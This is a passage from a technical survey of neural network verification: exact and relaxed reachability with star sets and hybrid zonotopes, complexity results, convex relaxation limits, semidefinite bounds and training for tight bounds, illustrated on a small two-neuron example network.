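A linear layer changes the centre c and generators V as it does for a zonotope, and leaves P unchanged. To keep only the points with hᵀx ≤ g, the method adds the inequality (hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc to P and leaves c and V unchanged. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool built on star sets, cites the ease of these two operations as their main advantage over ordinary polyhedra.

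At a ReLU, the method first finds the neuron's range by solving two linear programs over P. A stable neuron needs no cut. For an unstable neuron, the method makes two copies of the star:

- The "on" copy gains the inequality that the neuron's input is at least 0. Its centre and generators stay the same.
- The "off" copy gains the opposite inequality, and the neuron's entries in c and V become zero.

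In the small network, the first star has s = α₁ + α₂ and t = α₁ − α₂, where the multipliers α₁ and α₂ are both between −1 and 1. Cutting on s gives one star with α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and another with α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, where the first coordinate becomes 0. Cutting each of these on t gives four stars, one for each row of the table. The last layer adds the two coordinates, and solving linear programs gives the range of the sum.

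The multipliers here are the network's inputs, so the predicate of each final star describes the input region that produced it. If a final star contains an unsafe output, the linear program that finds the output also finds an input that causes it.

The same procedure works for any activation function made of straight pieces. Antal and colleagues give the rules for several, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no straight pieces, so the output sets of networks that use them are generally not unions of polytopes.

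An earlier method by Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, stores ordinary polyhedra and deletes any piece that lies inside the other piece from the same cut. In the small network this removes all the redundancy and leaves a single triangle, because the "off" half of the diamond flattens onto an edge of the "on" half at both cuts. The team applied the method to the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance and obtained exact output sets of tens to hundreds of polyhedra.

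Software errors and misprints can still make an exact result wrong, and running the network on a few inputs is a quick check. In the paper's worked example, the stated exact range of the second output is [1, 2], but the input (1, 1) gives a value of 3 for that output. The correct range is [1, 5].

### Relaxing the cut

To avoid the doubling, the star method can replace the cut with the triangle relaxation. For each unstable neuron, it adds a multiplier α′ to stand for the neuron's output and the triangle's three inequalities to P. It then sets the neuron's old entries in c and V to zero and adds a generator that links the neuron to α′. Since the triangle contains the graph of ReLU, the final star is an outer bound. Thirty unstable neurons add 30 multipliers and 90 inequalities to one star, whereas the exact method could produce more than a billion stars.

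For the small network, the relaxed star has y = α₃ + α₄, and y ranges over [0, 3], the triangle bound from the previous section.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) gives early timings on the ACAS Xu networks. On average, exact stars were almost 19 times faster than the exact solver Reluplex and more than 70 times faster than the polyhedron method. Relaxed stars were about 118 times faster than Reluplex, but only about six times faster than exact stars. This speedup over exact stars can be much larger on bigger networks because, as Antal and colleagues point out, the number of exact stars grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

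Exact computation can be combined with relaxation. Tran and colleagues also compute exactly until the number of polyhedra passes a chosen limit N, then merge them into N boxes and continue with intervals. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which extends stars to sets of images, reduces the work by first identifying the neurons that definitely need no cut, then computing exact ranges only for the rest.

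### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope stores all the pieces in one formula. It consists of the points

c + Gξ + Hσ, subject to Aξ + Bσ = q,

where each entry of ξ can be any number between −1 and 1, but each entry of σ must be exactly −1 or 1. The columns of H are the binary generators. Each choice of signs in σ gives one convex piece, so p binary generators can describe up to 2ᵖ pieces.

*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci et al., 2023) builds the graph of ReLU between −a and a from three copies of a parallelogram. The first copy has corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a), so its bottom and right-hand edges together form the graph. The second copy touches the first only along the bottom edge, and the third only along the right-hand edge. One binary generator switches between the second and third copies, and intersecting the result with the first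 copy leaves only the graph.

This takes four continuous generators, one binary generator and two equations for each neuron, plus one equation to connect the neuron to the layer before it. A network with N neurons therefore needs 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N equations. Stable neurons need fewer generators and equations, because their graph is a single line segment. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) count only unstable neurons in N for their own version.

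So the formula grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons, while the number of stars can grow exponentially. But to find the largest output, a solver must still choose the signs in σ. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program, and in the worst case the solver may have to try exponentially many combinations. Building the formula with exact ranges would require solving 2n such programs for a layer of n neurons, so Zhang and Xu use CROWN's linear bounds for the ranges instead. The final set stays exact, because a ReLU graph drawn over too wide a range is still correct at the values that occur. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) states that a must be large enough, because if the range is too narrow, the equations exclude some real inputs and the "exact" set can miss real outputs.

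The formula can describe all pairs (x, f(x)) at once. Ortiz and colleagues build this set once and intersect it with each new input set. Zhang and Xu also intersect it with a set of outputs to get the preimage, which is all the inputs that lead to those outputs.

Hybrid zonotopes also allow partial relaxation. If a sign in σ may take any value between −1 and 1, the neuron's exact graph becomes the triangle. Zhang and Xu limit the number of binary generators and keep the neurons with the largest triangles exact. The result is always an outer bound, which never gets looser as the limit rises and becomes exact when the limit reaches the number of unstable neurons. Raising the limit doesn't always tighten the bound, though. On the small network, limits of 0 and 1 both give [0, 3], and a limit of 2 gives [0, 2]. At a limit of 1, the first neuron is exact and the input (1, 1) gives s = 2 and t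 = 0, but the second neuron's triangle still allows it to return 1.

### Deciding whether an output can occur

Complexity theory shows how far a better algorithm could avoid this growth. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is equivalent to the conjecture P ≠ NP.

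In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with piecewise linear activation functions has an input that satisfies one given list of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if each inequality restricts only a single variable.

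The activation pattern serves as the certificate for reachability, because the network is linear once the right pattern is given, and a single linear program can then check the answer. An earlier proof used the input itself as the certificate but did not show that a suitable input can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, fixed this gap by using the pattern instead.

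To prove hardness, they turn a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. For n variables and m clauses, the network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and computes

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − vⱼ).

Here vⱼ is the sum of the three terms of clause j, with x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. Each bracket equals |xᵢ − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, each subtracted term is 0 if its clause is satisfied and 1 if it is not. So y is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only when the inputs are all 0 or 1 and satisfy every clause.

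A smaller example uses two variables and the clauses "p or q" and "not p or not q". The formula becomes

y = |p − ½| + |q − ½| − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(p + q − 1).

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both solve the puzzle and give y = 1, which is n/2. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (½, ½) all give y = 0.

The problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is restricted to −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d.

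### Approximation, input dimension and depth

Approximating the largest output is also hard. Approximating a positive maximum within a factor of 10, for example, means returning a number between a tenth of the maximum and ten times the maximum. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is NP-hard for any factor, however large, and credits the proof to a 2025 paper. The problem is hard because any such estimate would reveal whether the maximum is positive, which is already hard to decide. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time outer bound can stay within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network.

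Hybrid zonotopes have a related limit. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) proves that for one way of building them, relaxing all the signs gives the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the output set. A linear program over the hull would find the exact maximum, so no polynomial-time procedure can build such a description for every network unless P = NP.

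NP-hardness alone leaves open whether the problem becomes easy when the network has few inputs. Froese and colleagues address this with three measures of size: the number of inputs d, the number of layers ℓ (including the output layer, so ℓ = 2 means one hidden layer) and the largest number of neurons n in any hidden layer. Their algorithm lists the linear regions layer by layer. It stores each region's inequalities and its linear function, and cuts the region wherever a neuron of the next layer switches. In d dimensions, n cuts produce at most about nᵈ pieces. After ℓ − 1 hidden layers, the number of regions is therefore at most about

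n^((ℓ−1)d).

The algorithm then solves a linear program on each region. With 100 neurons in a single hidden layer, the formula gives 10⁴ regions for two inputs and 10¹⁰ for five. A second hidden layer of the same size squares both numbers.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that no algorithm can do much better in general. This unproved assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, says that no algorithm solves every 3SAT puzzle with n variables in 2^o(n) steps. The notation o(n) means an exponent that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. Under this hypothesis, Froese and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of layers ℓ ≥ 2, no algorithm approximates the maximum within any factor in time

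ρ(d) · N^o(d),

where N is the length of the problem in bits and ρ can be any function at all. The exponent on N must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, as it does when we list all the regions. In this sense listing the regions is essentially optimal, although a better algorithm could still reduce the exponent by a constant factor.

The proof for one hidden layer encodes a graph problem as a network. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether we can pick one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has only k inputs, one for each colour. Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. For each colour, the network adds a function of that colour's input, with a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of each node of that colour. For each pair of colours,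 it adds a function of the sum of their two inputs, with a spike of height 1 wherever that sum equals the sum for two nodes of those colours that share an edge. If a suitable choice of nodes exists, all the functions can reach 1 together and the maximum is T = k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise the maximum is at most T − 1. We could distinguish the two cases using an estimate of the maximum with an error below ½, so small additive errors are as hard to guarantee as multiplicative ones.

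Depth can make the problem hard even with a single input. A layer of two neurons can fold an interval in half and stretch it back to full length, doubling the number of linear pieces, so twenty such layers give more than a million. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard for networks with one input, if the number of layers is unlimited.

Their work also shows that checking whether one zonotope contains another can be hard. Consider a network without biases that adds terms ReLU(wᵢᵀx) and subtracts terms ReLU(vⱼᵀx). The sum of the added terms is the largest value of zᵀx over all points z in a zonotope whose generators come from the vectors wᵢ. The sum of the subtracted terms is the same maximum over a second zonotope, with generators from the vectors vⱼ. The network has a positive output for some x exactly when the second zonotope does not contain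 the first. So if the outer bound and the permitted set are both zonotopes, checking whether the permitted set contains the outer bound can be as hard as the original problem. The check is still easy when linear inequalities describe the permitted set.

### What hardness means for a particular network

These are worst-case results. If the assumptions hold, no algorithm is fast on every network, but one may still be fast on the networks people use. The hard examples in the proofs have weights that encode a logic puzzle or a graph, and training isn't designed to produce such weights. Sälzer and Lange point out that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for NP-hardness. The architecture alone therefore can't guarantee a fast computation, but a given trained network isn't necessarily a hard case.

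For one network and one input set, the number of unstable neurons is a better guide to how much computation is needed. With ten unstable neurons, solving at most 1,024 linear programs gives the exact maximum, however many stable neurons there are. A smaller input set usually leaves fewer neurons unstable. If the inputs of the small network stay within 0.2 of (0.7, 0.1), both neurons are always on, so y = 2x₁ and the exact output set is [1, 1.8] without any cuts. Exact analysis of the same network can therefore be easy for small input changes and infeasible for large ones.

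An exact output set can need far fewer polyhedra than the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the general formula allows about 10⁵¹ regions. Tran and colleagues needed at most hundreds of polyhedra for the input sets they studied. No theorem guarantees such small numbers for trained networks, and image classifiers have far more inputs and neurons.

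Answering a yes-or-no question can also take much less work than computing the full output set, because a solver can stop at the first violation it finds and skip any region that a quick outer bound already proves safe.

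## How tight an outer bound can be made

The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 on the small network's output, y = ReLU(s) + ReLU(t), although the true maximum is 2. Exact methods remove this error but can take exponential time. Faster methods reduce it, and sometimes remove it, by bounding several neurons together, splitting the problem, tracking products of neurons or skipping the interior of the input set. Engineers can also train a network so that simple bounds on it are tight.

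### Bounding neurons one at a time or together

A single-neuron relaxation replaces the graph of each ReLU with a convex set and treats each neuron separately. The triangle is the smallest such set, and it already lets both neurons of the small network return 1.5 at the input (1, 0). Every single-neuron relaxation of this network therefore allows an output of 3, whatever slopes or solver it uses.

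Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, credit Salman and colleagues with showing in 2019 that the triangle limits the precision of a range of popular methods. On many networks, even with the triangle, the share of inputs proved robust was substantially smaller than the share on which attacks failed.

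A joint bound on both neurons removes the error. The sum ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) is a convex function, so over the diamond of possible pairs (s, t) it never exceeds a linear function that agrees with it at the corners. It equals 2 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 0 at the other two corners, which gives

ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) ≤ (s + t)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

Adding the two single-neuron lines gives (s + t)/2 + 2 instead. The slopes are the same, but the constant is larger by 1 because the separate lines must also hold at s = t = 2, a point that no input produces.

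*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a linear bound can be loose: geometric loss, which comes from enclosing the neurons' possible inputs in too large a set, and functional loss, which comes from choosing a poor linear bound over that set. In the small network, all the excess is geometric. No linear bound with the same slopes and a smaller constant holds over the whole box, and replacing the box with the diamond eliminates the error.

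The smallest convex set for a group of neurons can have very many faces. Joint bounds can therefore take a lot of computation, so tools usually apply them to small groups within one layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, call such methods multi-neuron relaxations.

### Splitting

Splitting keeps the simple relaxation but applies it to smaller problems. A branch-and-bound verifier first computes an outer bound for the whole input set. If that bound doesn't settle the question, the verifier splits the problem and repeats the process on each piece. The largest upper bound over the pieces is an upper bound for the whole set.

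We can split the small network on the sign of s. Where s ≤ 0, the first neuron returns 0 and y is at most t/2 + 1, which is at most 2. Where s ≥ 0, the first neuron returns s exactly, but t can still take any value from −2 to 2, so the second neuron's triangle is as large as before. The overall bound therefore stays at 3, as it did for the hybrid zonotope with one exact neuron. Splitting on the sign of t as well makes the network linear on each of the four pieces, and the bound drops to 2.

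We can also split the input square. Cutting it in half along x₂ = 0 gives an upper bound of 8/3, or about 2.67. If we cut it into equal squares of side w, where w is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the bound is 2 + w/2.

| Pieces | Number | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| whole square | 1 | 3 |
| sign of s | 2 | 3 |
| halves of the square | 2 | 2.67 |
| squares of side 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| squares of side 0.5 | 16 | 2.25 |
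| signs of s and t | 4 | 2 |

Halving the side of the squares halves the error but quadruples their number, and the bound never reaches 2. With d inputs, halving every side multiplies the number of pieces by 2ᵈ, so input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Sign splitting reaches the exact answer, but it may need a piece for every combination of signs of the unstable neurons. A verifier can often stop well before that. To prove y ≤ 2.7, for example, it needs only the two halves of the square.

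### What convex relaxations can and cannot express

A loose bound might come from the particular network rather than the relaxation, since different networks can compute the same function. Baader and colleagues therefore ask which functions can be computed by at least one ReLU network for which a given relaxation returns the true output range on every input box.

With one input, tighter relaxations give exact bounds for more functions, provided a suitable network computes the function. Intervals are exact for every piecewise linear function that never decreases, but they fail for some convex functions, such as |x|. The triangle relaxation is also exact for every convex piecewise linear function. A joint bound on all the neurons of a single hidden layer is exact for every piecewise linear function.

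With two inputs, every single-neuron relaxation fails on a function as simple as the maximum. The obvious network computes

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Over inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle allows values up to (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. A larger network can't fix this. A finite ReLU network has finitely many creases, so around some point on the line x₁ = x₂ there is a small region where each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Baader and colleagues show that the obvious network can replace the whole network within this region without making the triangle's bounds any looser. The obvious network's bounds are still too loose there, so the original network's bounds must be too.

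The theorem rules out exact bounds but not close ones. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and has interval bounds as close to the true range as desired.

Multi-neuron relaxations can bound the maximum exactly. Mao and colleagues use the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which limits the output to 1. It links an unstable neuron to a stable one that carries x₂, so a method that groups only unstable neurons would not include it and would return 1.5 again.

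Joint bounds can also be inexact in deeper networks, even if each bound covers a whole layer. In Mao and colleagues' example, the outputs (u₁, u₂) of the first hidden layer fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus the line segments from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 everywhere on that set. But any convex set containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the function is 0. A convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time passes this point on to the next layer, even though the first layer can't output it, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0.

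Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large constant can make the error arbitrarily large, and Mao and colleagues prove that the relative error can also grow without limit. Bounding several layers together doesn't avoid the problem. For any fixed share of the layers that is less than all of them, adding enough layers that only copy their input keeps the two parts of the example separate. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier, and they have checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The result concerns the worst-case network, so it gives no estimate of the error on a trained one.

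They also prove that for any network and input set, there is an equivalent network for which layer-by-layer joint bounds are exact. The proof appends a few neurons that clip the output to its true range. They contrast this with Baader and colleagues' theorem, but that theorem requires exact bounds on every box at once, whereas theirs fixes one input set. For one fixed set, clipping works even with plain intervals. For instance, replacing the small network's y with 2 − ReLU(2 − y) turns the interval bound [0, 4] into the exact [0, 2]. Clipping doesn't help in practice, because building the clip requires already knowing the true range. The maximum function is better evidence of a real difference between joint bounds and intervals, since the joint bound on its network is exact on every box.

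Joint bounds can also reduce splitting. In Mao and colleagues' analysis, branch-and-bound with single-neuron relaxations stops splitting a piece only when all its neurons are stable, so the small network needs four pieces. With the best joint bound on each layer, branch-and-bound can stop as soon as the piece has a convex image at every layer. The small network then needs only one piece, because ReLU turns the diamond into a single triangle. Mao and colleagues prove that joint bounds never need more pieces under these rules and sometimes need exponentially fewer than DeepPoly, though each piece takes longer to bound.

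### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations represent the dependence between neurons through products of their values. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) start by writing each neuron's input as z = p − n, where p and n are non-negative and p · n = 0. This makes p equal to ReLU(z) and leaves p · n = 0 as the only nonlinear condition on the network.

The method collects all these values in a vector λ and adds a matrix Λ of new variables, one for each product of two entries of λ. The condition p · n = 0 becomes a linear constraint that sets one entry of Λ to zero. The only difficult constraint left is Λ = λλᵀ, which requires each entry of Λ to equal the product it represents.

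The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one. A larger matrix Z, formed from Λ, λ and the number 1, must be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀZv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Actual products always satisfy this condition, because vᵀZv is then a square. Solvers can optimise a linear function over positive semidefinite matrices in polynomial time.

We can work out the bound for the small network by hand. Write p for ReLU(s) and q for ReLU(t). Since p is either 0 or s, p² = ps, and so (p − s/2)² = s²/4. The same holds for q and t. Adding the two equations gives

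(p − s/2)² + (q − t/2)² = (s² + t²)/4 = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 ≤ 1.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 have a sum of at most √2. Therefore y = p + q ≤ (s + t)/2 + √2 = x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. Each step also holds for the relaxed products. If we write the input limits as x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1, the standard semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this bound, which is tighter than the bound from any single-neuron relaxation and requires no splitting.

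The doubly non-negative relaxation also requires every entry of Z to be non-negative. Actual solutions satisfy this too, because λ contains only non-negative numbers. The stricter condition that Z = BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries would make the bound exact, but even testing whether a matrix has this form is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative bound therefore lies between the semidefinite bound and the exact optimum. In an example from Zhang, Papalia and colleagues with the same two neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the doubly non-negative relaxation allows a strictly smaller set of output pairs than the semidefinite one.

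They measured the remaining gaps on random two-input networks by comparing against an exact mixed-integer solver. On a small test architecture with 10 hidden neurons, their fast version of the relaxation matched the exact optimum in 95 per cent of cases. They then tried wider and deeper networks, generating 100 at random for each shape. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, while the standard semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew.

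The fast version replaces Z with YYᵀ, where Y has two columns, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square. But the problem is no longer convex, so the solver can stop at a local optimum, which isn't a safe outer bound because the relaxation may allow a more extreme output. Depending on the network's shape, the solver found the relaxation's global optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of cases.

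Zhang, Papalia and colleagues therefore add a test that certifies when the solver has found the true optimum. The test never approved a wrong answer in their experiments. However, it requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original one, so the complete method isn't yet as fast as the solver alone. The experiments also used tiny, untrained networks, and it isn't yet known whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on large trained ones.

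Network size is the main obstacle for semidefinite methods in general. According to Chiu and colleagues, these methods require too much computation to be practical above about 10,000 neurons, whereas methods like CROWN scale to millions. Their own method uses semidefinite reasoning to choose better lines for CROWN's backward pass. It is designed for input sets that are balls, containing every image within a given Euclidean distance of the original. Boxes fit balls badly in high dimensions. In 784 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

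An earlier version of the method used ellipsoids aligned with the axes. But a layer's weights usually tilt an ellipsoid, and an aligned ellipsoid that encloses the tilted one can be much wider in some directions. The new version keeps the tilted shape. It also replaces the computationally demanding semidefinite condition with a simpler one that implies it, so the bounds remain sound. On five image classifiers for digits and small colour photographs, Chiu and colleagues report gains in verified accuracy of 17 to 57.5 per cent over the best earlier methods.

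### Propagating only the boundary

When a network meets certain conditions, a verifier can ignore the interior of the input set. Liang and colleagues give two such conditions.

The stricter condition is that the network is a homeomorphism on the input set, which means that it is continuous and one-to-one, and its inverse is continuous. It then sends the boundary of the input set exactly onto the boundary of the output set. If an outer bound on the boundary's outputs lies inside a convex safe set, the whole output set does too. (Liang and colleagues allow any simply connected safe set, but in three dimensions a hollow ball is simply connected and could contain the boundary of an output set without its middle.)

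A homeomorphism needs as many outputs as inputs. Some architectures are homeomorphisms by design, including neural ODEs, which compute their output by solving a differential equation. For other smooth networks, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to check that the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, is never zero on the input set. This check proves only that the network is one-to-one near each point, but that is enough for the safety argument, because interior inputs still map to the interior of the output set.

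The weaker condition is that the network is an open map, which sends every open set to an open set. Every boundary point of the output set then comes from the boundary of the input set, although some boundary inputs may land in the interior. A network is an open map if

- no layer has more neurons than the layer before it,
- every weight matrix has full rank, and
- every activation function is continuous and strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

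The condition on layer sizes matters. For example, a network with one input and two hidden neurons can compute 1 − |x|. On the input set [−1, 1], its output is 0 at both boundary points but 1 at the centre.

Sigmoid and leaky ReLU meet the third condition, but ordinary ReLU does not, because it is flat on one side. If the safe set is convex, the conclusion still extends to ReLU networks that meet the other two conditions, because replacing ReLU with a leaky ReLU of small enough slope gives a network that meets all three and whose outputs are as close to the original's as we like. The small network has layers of 2, 2 and 1 neurons, and the boundary of its input square produces the full output set [0, 2].

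A verifier needs fewer pieces if it skips the interior. Cutting each side of a square into k parts gives k² pieces for the whole square but only 4k for its boundary. Liang and colleagues counted how many pieces they needed to prove a safety property for three networks with two inputs and two outputs.

| Network | Pieces, whole set | Pieces, boundary only |
|---|---|---|
| tanh network, 5 hidden neurons | 10,000 | 400 |
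| neural ODE | 49 | 16 |
| sigmoid network, 5 hidden layers of 10 neurons | 64 | 20 |

In the last two cases, the boundary also needed fewer cuts per side (4 instead of 7, and 5 instead of 8), because edges are thinner than squares and are less affected by the wrapping effect. Total computing time for these two networks, including the failed attempts with fewer pieces, fell by 72 per cent.

A verifier can skip any part of the input set where the conditions hold. In one example, Liang and colleagues divided a square into 40,000 cells and needed to process only 9,071 of them.

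The advantage is smaller with many inputs, because the input box then has many faces, each with almost as many dimensions as the box itself. The box around a 784-pixel image has 1,568 faces, and on each one 783 pixels can still vary. On random networks with 50 inputs, using only the boundary narrowed the zonotope bounds by an average of 7 to 23 per cent. With 80 inputs and smaller input sets, the average reduction was 2 to 6 per cent.

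### Training for tight bounds

The methods above take the network as given. If engineers can still train it, they can make the bounds tighter by changing the network itself. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, pass a zonotope through the network at every training step and penalise the size of the resulting output zonotope. Wendl and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning. For a single output with target y*, their loss is

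½(c − y*)² + (η/ε) ln(2(|g₁| + |g₂| + …)),

where c is the zonotope's centre, the g's are its generators, ε is the size of the input set and η sets the weight of the penalty. The first term moves the centre towards the target. The second shrinks the generators, which pulls every possible output towards the centre. Each point in the zonotope therefore has its own gradient, whereas most earlier methods use only the gradient of the worst output. Koller and colleagues report competitive accuracy, and fast polynomial-time methods can verify the resulting networks without splitting.

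Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, change the architecture so that bounds need no set propagation at all. Their network computes f = Φ₊ − Φ₋, where Φ₊ and Φ₋ are subnetworks whose outputs never decrease when an input increases. They ensure this by replacing every weight with its absolute value and using activation functions that never decrease. For an input box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, the output must lie in

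[Φ₊(a) − Φ₋(b), Φ₊(b) − Φ₋(a)].

This needs only two runs of the network, one at each corner. The width of the interval has a simple formula in terms of the weights, so training can penalise the width directly.

A function can have several decompositions, and some give tighter bounds than others. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, whose true output set is [0, 1]. With Φ₊ = x and Φ₋ = 2 max(x − 1, 0), the bound is [−2, 2]. With Φ₊ = min(x, 1) and Φ₋ = max(x − 1, 0), it is [−1, 1].

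No decomposition of this function gives a width below 2. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width is at least the function's total variation, which is the largest total rise and fall of the output along any sequence of inputs in which no coordinate decreases. Here the output rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so its total variation is 2. They also prove that some pair of non-decreasing functions gives a width equal to the total variation.

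The total variation can be much larger than the true output range. In the small network, the inputs (−1, −1), (0, −1), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give the outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the output changes by 1 at each step and by 4 in total. Even the best decomposition therefore gives a bound of width at least 4, no narrower than the interval bound [0, 4].

The restriction on the weights had little effect on accuracy. Fingerhut and colleagues measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the data that the network explains, and on average R² was at most 0.011 lower than for ordinary networks. So far they have tested the method only on regression tasks. Engineers also have to choose this architecture before training, so the method can't tighten the bounds of an existing network.

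### Measuring tightness without the exact set

For tiny networks, an exact solver can show how loose a bound is. For larger ones, researchers often compare the bound with a sample. Fingerhut and colleagues add up the widths of the outputs and report

tightness ratio = (width of the outer bound) / (width of the sampled outputs).

The sampled outputs all belong to the true output set, so their width can't exceed the true width. The ratio of the bound's width to the sampled width can overstate how loose the bound is, but can't understate it. For the small network, the triangle's bound [0, 3] is 1.5 times as wide as the true output set. The sample {0.4, 1, 1.4} has width 1, so the measured ratio is 3, twice the true ratio.

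The true ratio lies between 1 and the measured ratio, so a measured ratio close to 1 is strong evidence that the bound is tight. A large measured ratio is harder to interpret, because the bound may be loose or the sample may have missed much of the output set.

When Fingerhut and colleagues trained a network on a simple function of one variable without the width penalty, the ratio was 1.82. A moderate penalty reduced it to 1.004, and R² rose slightly, from 0.985 to 0.988. With a penalty 20 times as strong, the ratio was 1.000 but R² fell to 0.939. The moderate penalty had already made the bound almost exact, so the stronger one could only narrow it further by flattening the function. The width of a bound alone is therefore a poor measure of training, because even a useless network that always returns the same number has a perfect bound.

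The next table compares methods by the same ratio, using eight-layer mixed-monotone networks trained on the same function. α-CROWN is the version of CROWN that adjusts the slopes of its lower lines by gradient descent.

| Method | Tightness ratio | Time per bound |
|---|---|---|
| two runs at opposite corners | 1.053 | 0.21 ms |
| intervals | 1.053 | 2.35 ms |
| CROWN | 1.264 | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

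Intervals give the same bound as the two runs because both subnetworks are monotone. Zonotopes, which the team ran in different software, had a ratio of 1.441. Depth affects these ratios a great deal. In a separate test with only two layers, the mixed-monotone bound had a ratio of 5.92, compared with 1.08 for zonotopes.

Comparing methods on the same network with the same sample cancels out the sampling error. The two-run bound is about 5.1 per cent wider than α-CROWN's (1.053 / 1.002), however much of the output set the sample missed.

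An outer bound can also limit how much of the output range a sample could have missed. In a test with 100 inputs, the mixed-monotone bound was 1.167 times as wide as the sampled range, so the sampled range covered at least 86 per cent of the true width. The zonotope bound in the same test was 360 times as wide as the sampled range. If sampling covered a similar share of the true width in that case, the zonotope bound was more than 300 times the true width.

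## One procedure run outward and inward: zonotopes cut by quadrant

A sample of outputs limits how loose an outer bound can be, but it consists of isolated points. An inner bound is a region of actual outputs, and if it comes from the same construction as the outer bound, we can compare the two piece by piece. In 2020, Kopetzki and Günnemann introduced such a pair of methods for ReLU networks, called RsO and RsU (reachable set over- and under-approximation). Both carry zonotopes through the network layer by layer and cut them in the same places. RsO then encloses each piece in a zonotope, and RsU fits a zonotope inside it.

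### The cut

Suppose a linear layer has produced a zonotope Z with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₙ. Write g_{j,d} for coordinate d of generator gⱼ. Over Z, coordinate d runs from l_d to u_d, where

l_d = c_d − Σⱼ |g_{j,d}| and u_d = c_d + Σⱼ |g_{j,d}|.

Like the earlier zonotope rule, both methods treat stable neurons exactly. They cut Z only along the coordinates of unstable neurons, where l_d is negative and u_d is positive.

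Choosing a sign for each unstable coordinate picks out one quadrant. Let S be the part of Z in that quadrant. On S, ReLU sets the non-positive coordinates to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The method approximates S by a new zonotope Ẑ, sets those coordinates of Ẑ to zero, and passes the result to the next layer. All the error comes from replacing S, which is usually not a zonotope, with Ẑ.

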